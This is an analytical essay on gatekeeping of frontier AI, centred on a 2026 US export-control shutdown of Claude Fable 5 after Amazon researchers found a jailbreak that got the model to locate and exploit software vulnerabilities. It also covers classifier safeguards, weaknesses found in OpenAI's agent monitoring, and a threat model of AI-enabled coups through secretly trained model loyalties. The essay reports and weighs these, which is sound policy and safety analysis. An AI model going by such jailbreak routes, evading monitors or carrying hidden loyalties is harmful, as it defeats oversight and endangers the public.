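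History gives some support to people who act alone. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, and many people are now glad he did. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues from the historical record that such defiance has usually helped. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record doesn't clearly favour their advice, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Past dissenters usually had to overcome strong pressure to conform, whereas a laboratory that wants to release a profitable model has investors encouraging it to do so.

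### When five votes count as one

The three-of-five vote is rarely wrong because at least three people have to be wrong about the same model. If each person has a 5% error rate, the probability that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the cases where four or five are wrong brings the total to about 0.12%.

Changing the threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. If four of the five have to approve, a dangerous model gets out 0.003% of the time, but a safe one stays blocked 2.3% of the time. Society could therefore require more approvals for irreversible releases than for reversible ones.

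This assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that something misleads all five in 1% of cases, and that each voter is still wrong 5% of the time overall. The vote is then wrong about 1.1% of the time, roughly nine times as often as before. Adding voters barely helps, because even a hundred would all be wrong in that 1% of cases. If the voters shared every mistake, the vote would be wrong 5% of the time, and a single gatekeeper would be just as reliable.

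Shared causes of failure are easy to find. The same president can dismiss the heads of five different agencies, and five laboratories may rely on one set of tests with one blind spot. AI reviewers have this problem too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues, who studied over 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, random guessing would produce a match only a third of the time. A company that asks five models to check one another's work may therefore get much less than five independent opinions.

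Borders limit what any of these arrangements can do. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the unilateralist's curse applies to governments instead of laboratories, and the most permissive government decides for everyone. A gatekeeper in one country can prevent a mistaken release worldwide only while no other country has a comparable model.

### Three days on sale

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example so far of a gatekeeper blocking a frontier model already in public use. Before the shutdown, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. The order set up a voluntary arrangement, rather than a licensing system, in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026).

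Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As with the 5.2 versions, both were the same underlying model. The public got Fable, with strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners got Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had warned that without its safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The danger of releasing Fable 5 depended on whether those safeguards worked.

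Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, as they have for every other model.

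Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, setting off a frenzied few days.

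At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, with immediate effect, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

Although Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Americans lost a service that the government had never barred them from using. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

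The order also affected people who used Claude only through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that software built on Claude might stop working even at companies with only American staff. Some of the partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair security holes were abroad, and according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), losing the model set back the cyber capabilities of American allies.

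Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. Fable 5 had scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 45.7%, so most customers could switch to a somewhat worse model. OpenAI's models were also still on sale. The order would have done far more damage if Fable 5 had been the only good model available, or if hospitals and power companies had already depended on it.

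### What the government explained, and what it didn't

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government did not publish the letter. The public first heard the administration's case from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, whose account Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter. Sacks argued that if the safeguards failed, Fable 5 would give Mythos's hacking ability to people who shouldn't have it. He said a trusted partner had demonstrated such a failure, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official went further and accused the company of "recklessness".

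Anthropic gave a very different account. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no laboratory could release anything new.

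The two accounts differ on what officials had asked for. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic could probably block one jailbreak technique over a weekend, but that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has no jailbreaks. Amodei's refusal looks stubborn if officials only wanted one technique blocked, but he had no way to comply if they wanted a guarantee.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The method is fast because the department can skip the usual public consultation.

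Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, revealing that Lutnick had relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this odd, since the order covered foreigners of every nationality and Lutnick had named no military use that the models made possible.

Officials also stretched the meaning of "export", since Fable's users never receive its weights. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that people can train a rival model on a large number of Fable's answers, but according to Harvard Law Review, the existing rules pointed against that argument. Rozenshtein noted that in January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already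 covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what tests the department had relied on and whether models still on sale had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted. A company facing an ordinary licensing decision would expect to know most of this beforehand.

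### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic tested other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much older model.

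Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block any that look dangerous. The company trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more programmers who are doing nothing wrong.

A classifier is also a gatekeeper, and it makes the same two kinds of mistake. Anthropic had set Fable's classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who got past it would usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic thought this was what the Amazon researchers had done. But when a classifier wrongly blocks a request, one user loses one answer from the model and an older model takes over the request, whereas Lutnick's order took the whole model away from every user.

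On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted the selected users more than they trusted the safeguards, which is how access control generally works. The public had to wait longer, despite having done nothing to lose the government's trust.

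Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments also included earlier access for officials to its most capable models, staff to help with the testing and a significant amount of compute for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. One of the four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon technique would score close to zero on it.

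### A kill switch or a brake

The 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 gave critics of chokepoints a strong example. A few hours after one official wrote a letter on a Friday afternoon, a service used around the world was shut down. In The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, the crypto investor Jake Brukhman said that people have access to AI only at the pleasure of a few companies and the whim of the government. Illia Polosukhin, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, said the United States had shown that it could ban any American internet product on a whim. Both men have a financial stake in decentralised AI, but many people without one were just as alarmed.

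Some critics of the order normally favour regulation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a long-standing supporter of AI oversight, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. AI Village, a community of security researchers, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that governments have a right to regulate AI companies, but helped write an open letter asking officials to reconsider. A researcher quoted by the R Street Institute had seen the Amazon findings and thought the questions were the kind defenders normally ask. She thought the order was counterproductive because it took a useful tool away from the people who repair software.

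Defenders of the shutdown can argue that the government may have been right. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to sell to the public without protections. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people could easily get around those protections, the public version was also dangerous by the company's own reasoning. Because a hacker wouldn't wait for a public consultation, somebody had to be able to act before the facts were certain.

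They can also point out that Amodei had asked for something similar. Days before the order, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if a third party's assessment showed unacceptable risks, and he named cybersecurity as one of four such risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that officials acted on a cybersecurity concern raised by a third party, Amazon. But in the same essay Amodei asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The order matches only half of his proposal, because an unpublished letter without stated criteria provides neither protection.

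The defenders' better argument is that the order was reversible. The government stopped the model the day it issued the order, looked at the evidence, got a fix and allowed the model back after 18 days. None of this would have been possible with open weights, as the LLaMA leak showed. Haseeb Qureshi, another crypto investor, told The Defiant that a model like Mythos was "basically a bazooka" and that he didn't want North Korea to have it.

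Reversibility also changes the earlier calculation. If a model can be withdrawn after its release, a wrong release does harm only until somebody notices, so the initial rule can be more permissive. A wrongful block also does less harm if the gatekeeper lifts it quickly. A hosted model allows both corrections, which is an advantage over open weights. But the gatekeeper has to be willing to admit the mistake, and how quickly she does so may depend on who is asking. Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world and could put large teams to work on the problem. A start-up with one product might have gone bankrupt during those 18 days, before the block was lifted.

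Shutdown orders may also become less effective with use. Fortune (2026) expected the Fable 5 order to push customers towards open models, including Chinese ones, because neither their developers nor any government can switch them off. The next order would then affect fewer customers. The government could end up able to shut down harmless American products but not the most dangerous model in circulation.

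IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took the middle view that the order was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong tool. Officials wanted to stop a model quickly, and export law was probably the only tool available, so they restricted foreigners even though the worry was about hackers of any nationality. This account explains the odd choice of rule better than a plan to cut off Europe does. If it is right, a law written for the purpose could have worked as quickly and avoided much of the collateral damage, for example by requiring Anthropic to switch off only the cybersecurity functions.

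### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

Outsiders can't tell how dangerous Fable 5 was in June. Anthropic ran the tests showing that weaker models could do the same things, and it had a lot to gain from that result. The government never published an assessment to compare with Anthropic's.

The tests would not settle the matter even if everyone accepted them. They show that what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5 was nothing special, but not what a more determined attacker could have got by developing the same technique. Anthropic says the method did not expose any of Mythos's special abilities, and it may well be right. But Mowshowitz noted that, by Anthropic's own account, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a more substantial jailbreak before the launch.

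The end of the dispute offers some support for Anthropic's side. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, had tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Officials also lifted the controls once a classifier blocked the one known technique, which should not have reassured them if they believed the safeguards were weak in general. But they may still have believed that and lifted the controls because a longer ban was becoming embarrassing.

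Nobody has reported a serious attack that used Fable 5 during its three days on sale, which is roughly what one would expect from either a safe model or a dangerous one that criminals hadn't yet learned to use. No one can know what would have happened in the following 18 days if the model had stayed online.

The government's motives are equally unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied the link. Even if the officials were sincere, a published standard would have let anyone check whether they applied it to GPT-5.5.

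One case is also weak evidence of how often gatekeepers go wrong. Even if the order was a mistake, an official with a 5% error rate would eventually make one. Estimating the rate would require a record of many decisions and the reasons for each, and private letters don't create such a record.

### Would more signatures have helped?

The order needed only one signature. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter such as this one. So the government could impose the restriction with less scrutiny than it might need to license an exception to it.

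Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon. He said the decision came from the department's own evaluation of the risks, and that the technical assessment was CAISI's job. CAISI's assessment would be a second opinion from within the same department.

Suppose the government had needed votes from three of the four departments to block a model. If each department voted to block 5% of safe models and they judged independently, the government would block about 0.05% of safe models. But the departments would all have read the same Amazon report, and all four secretaries serve at the president's pleasure. If the report was misleading, or the president had already made up his mind, the other three votes would have added little protection. A court or the British institute would have been a more independent check, since neither takes orders from the White House.

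A vote also takes time, and speed was the best argument for the June order. Legislators could let one official stop a model for a short period and require wider agreement to keep it blocked. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly did this by limiting provisional orders to 45 days, but the Fable shutdown lasted less than half that long. The bill also provided for a quick hearing, which would have helped Anthropic more because Lutnick would have had to give his reasons there.

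## Does a chokepoint give its holder too much power?

A quick hearing makes an official explain a decision, but officials can use a chokepoint for purposes unrelated to safety, such as forcing a company to obey them. Governments did this in other industries long before anyone sold AI models.

### How a network hub becomes a weapon

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to grow lopsided. A bank that joins a payment network gains most by connecting where other banks already are, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, and can cut off an opponent, which they called the chokepoint effect.

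One of their cases was SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Banks had joined SWIFT because it was convenient. Once they saw the danger, they couldn't easily leave because the other banks still used it.

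According to Farrell and Newman, a state can exploit a hub only if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. In their other case, the internet, American agencies could collect a great deal of what passed through American companies, but they had much less legal power to make those companies cut people off.

The United States has legal authority over much of the AI supply chain, since most of the leading chip designers, cloud companies and laboratories are American. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in two courts about how far US law allows officials to use that authority.

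### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials told the company to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

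Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

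Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Quartz (2026) noted that Congress had written both laws to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and that the Pentagon had never used the label against an American company.

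The ban on contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer would have been. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic most of its computers, and they also sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the American military. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's supply chain without owning any of it, because Anthropic's suppliers could hardly afford to lose the Pentagon's business.

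### Two laws, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed about what the Pentagon had done.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
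| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin wrote the San Francisco decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Officials had first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon installed it, but by then nobody disputed that it couldn't. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Their only remaining argument was that they couldn't trust a company that criticised them in the press.

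Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech without first giving it a fair chance to respond. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its AI supplier.

The Washington court read its law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's holding that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't stay on an old version forever. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which officials took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s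 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

The Pentagon was therefore also complaining about a chokepoint. It depended on a private company that it couldn't fully check and that could decide what the next model would refuse to do. This is a reasonable worry, and many people who dislike Hegseth's methods would still rather have elected governments than software companies set military policy.

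But the Pentagon could have dealt with that worry by switching suppliers. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading an official could find a similar risk with almost any developer. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not restrictions that a supplier states openly in its contract.

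In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

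The episode is good evidence that officials will use a control point to punish a company that defies them, but weaker evidence that nobody can stop them. Lin suspended the most dangerous measures in late March, about a month after they began, and struck them down in August. But the other designation stayed in force, and Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might have given in by the deadline.

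### Do AI laws cover armies?

Buterin expected safety laws to exempt the military, and he has mostly been right about the laws passed so far. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, even those built by private companies. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not cover national defence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did.

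These exemptions don't necessarily show favouritism. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries, and California's legislature has little power over the American army. The exemptions are also narrower than Buterin's premise suggests, because they mostly depend on what an AI system is for rather than who made it. A laboratory that sells to the Pentagon still has to follow California's rules for the models it sells to everyone else. If the police start using a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the EU's rules apply to that use.

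Armed forces also have their own rules. A Pentagon directive requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. The restrictions that Hegseth objected to were in a private contract, and Lin noted in the order that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The contract would no longer protect anyone once the Pentagon had removed Anthropic's products, which Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported it planned to finish doing by 30 September.

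A licensing agency with the usual military exemptions could stop a start-up from releasing a dangerous model while a defence ministry built a similar one. The agency could still be useful, but this gap supports Buterin's view that it can't be society's only protection.

### Who got Mythos

Companies can also exploit a hub. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term to cover any "actor" that uses its network position to gain a bargaining advantage. A laboratory gains such a position when it has a much better model than anyone else and decides who may use it.

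In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, before attackers could get anything similar. It did so through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose named launch partners included Amazon's cloud service, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

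Nobody else could apply. A writer for the AI vendor WaveSpeed spent about forty minutes looking for a waiting list and found that there wasn't one.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet its security requirements before joining. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

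That is a sensible way to choose if places are scarce. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But the rule does little for a town hospital that runs custom software. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need tools like Mythos. If the number was 200,000, its 200 or so partners were about one in a thousand.

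The head start was also short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. By the time it released Mythos 5.2, OpenAI had a model called GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a cybersecurity test where the previous Mythos had scored 61.7%. (The two companies ran different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable.)

Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Until someone repairs a flaw, a list that includes it is valuable to thieves. The figure of 10,000 doesn't show how many flaws the partners had fixed, or how many they would have found with the models already on sale. Defenders almost certainly gained something, but nobody outside the programme can say how much of that gain came from keeping others out.

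Access has since become more open, and security teams and life scientists can now apply to verification programmes. Anthropic also plans a system that would run its safety checks on data stored on the customer's own computers, so customers would not have to trust the company as much with their secrets. Applicants Anthropic rejects still have to trust that it judged them fairly, unless a competitor will serve them.

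That kind of power is milder than Hegseth's. Anthropic can refuse to sell a bank its best model, but it can't stop the bank from buying OpenAI's. The danger would grow if one laboratory pulled so far ahead that its rivals' models were no substitute, and outsiders would need to know whether that was happening.

### What METR saw and couldn't publish

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to find out how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers received the same kind of access to internal systems as employees. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks,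 computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude.

It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered 1.3 or 3 times as fast plausible too. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, but this was a guess. If that is right, the laboratory with the best AI can use it to pull further ahead, which is how Buterin thought power might become concentrated without anyone choosing that outcome. But including other developers' models cut the estimated speed-up from 2 to 1.4 times, so the result depends a good deal on the method.

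METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't settle the matter themselves. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing a laboratory's best methods would intensify the race that safety researchers want to slow, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason.

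Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Even so, the public learned things from the assessment that it would not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of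 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still let METR's researchers back in. That suggests the company will tolerate some embarrassment. But METR was there by invitation, and a laboratory with something serious to hide could choose not to invite it.

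Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. A law could help by specifying what information staff may always give an approved evaluator.

OpenAI has also let evaluators examine its own controls. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside the company and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR hasn't verified this. A regulator with a legal right of entry could return to check the fixes.

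### A coup without soldiers

Secrecy about a laboratory's progress would matter most if someone could use its AI to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, do this. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do so.

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and a ruler can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days.

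Suppose a plot needs 100 people to cooperate, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI can do the work of 90 of them, the plotters need only ten people, and the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. People watch what others do, so their decisions aren't independent, but replacing most of them still removes many opportunities for someone to refuse or expose the plot.

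Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally, and not to the law.
- Somebody at a laboratory could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the loyalty might survive after governments and companies had started to rely on the model.
- A few people could keep for themselves an AI that is better than any human expert at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

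The scenario assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills a coup requires. Plotters would also have to control streets and buildings, so AI without robots would replace planners and clerks long before soldiers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, so someone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty today would probably have to deceive or recruit several colleagues.

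Davidson and colleagues want laboratories to enforce rules against misuse, inspect their models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the laboratories more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. These measures would restore some of the people, or at least the organisations, that could stop a plot by refusing to cooperate.

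Sharing Mythos adds risk, because every new user might misuse the model or let somebody steal it. Giving it to 200 vetted organisations is a compromise. Anthropic is no longer the only defender with such a tool, but most of those organisations have no say over what the company does with the model.

A supplier that can refuse to take part in mass surveillance is a safeguard against a government that abuses its power, but as Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic shows, to the government it looks like an unelected company interfering in a democracy. Congress could resolve this by deciding what military AI must refuse to do, so that neither the Secretary nor the company had to be trusted with the choice.

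### Would public control add a master or a check?

Supporters of chokepoints have a good reply to much of this, which is that the cost of AI had already concentrated it in a few hands. In an interview that *News You Can Use* (2025) reposted, Davidson said the chips for a frontier system already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Rejecting every licensing proposal would leave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as powerful as they are now, and nobody outside these companies would have the authority to refuse them permission.

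A regulator's power is also more limited. An official who can block a hacking model can't hack anyone with it, whereas the head of the laboratory could. If the company needs the official's consent, neither can release the model alone. On this view, public control increases the number of people who would have to cooperate in a plot.

Officials can trade their consent for concessions. A company waiting for permission will offer a lot to get it, and an AI company can offer AI. When the June order ended, Anthropic promised the government early access and computing power. These may be good for safety, but they also gave the state more use of AI, so the power to stop a model helped officials get more out of the company that made it.

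The terms of a settlement are therefore one of the better signs of which kind of control a country has. A regulator that asks only for repairs that would make the product safer is acting as a check, while one that asks for favours, exclusive access or silence is gaining power of its own. Outsiders can't see the difference when the talks are private, which is a strong reason to publish what each side agreed.

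It also matters whether someone the gatekeeper can't fire can reverse a decision before the company runs out of money, and whether the rule binds the gatekeeper's own side. A judge stepped in on one of the Pentagon's designations within about a month, but the appeals court left the other in place. The designations did little to bind the Pentagon itself, since Hegseth was trying to free his own department from restrictions. The licensing bills provide better appeals, but FRONTIER exempts the federal government.

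Finally, one could count how many organisations are still able to refuse a few years after the rule takes effect. The number of suppliers can be misleading. If the Pentagon bought AI from four companies that had all accepted "all lawful uses", a technical failure at one would do less harm than if there were only one supplier. But none of the four could use its contract to refuse a surveillance programme that the government's lawyers had approved.

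## How long can chip controls hold?

A supplier's refusal to sell works only until the customer finds another way to get the product. The United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence about how long a customer needs to find one.

The American controls are a demanding test of the claim that chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because Chinese companies have plenty of money and their government's support. The test may be too demanding, because the controls have to work without the Chinese government's help, whereas under an agreement like Plan A that government would help to find hidden chips.

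### Four years of rules and reversals

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both criteria, so the company made versions with slower connections for China, the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of these chips in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

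A second set of rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but could read its memory very quickly. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before BIS required a licence for them in April 2025.

| Date | What the American government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100, H100 and similar chips | Tighter |
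| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Dropped the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
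| September 2025 | Extended its blacklist to companies that listed firms own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider H200 sales to China | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need licences | Clarified |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | Tighter |

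The American government loosened its controls four times between May 2025 and January 2026. It suspended the blacklist extension about six weeks after introducing it (Federal Register, 2025). It lifted the H20 ban after three months, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, and sales didn't resume. Customers who expect a supplier to cut them off again have good reason to look for another.

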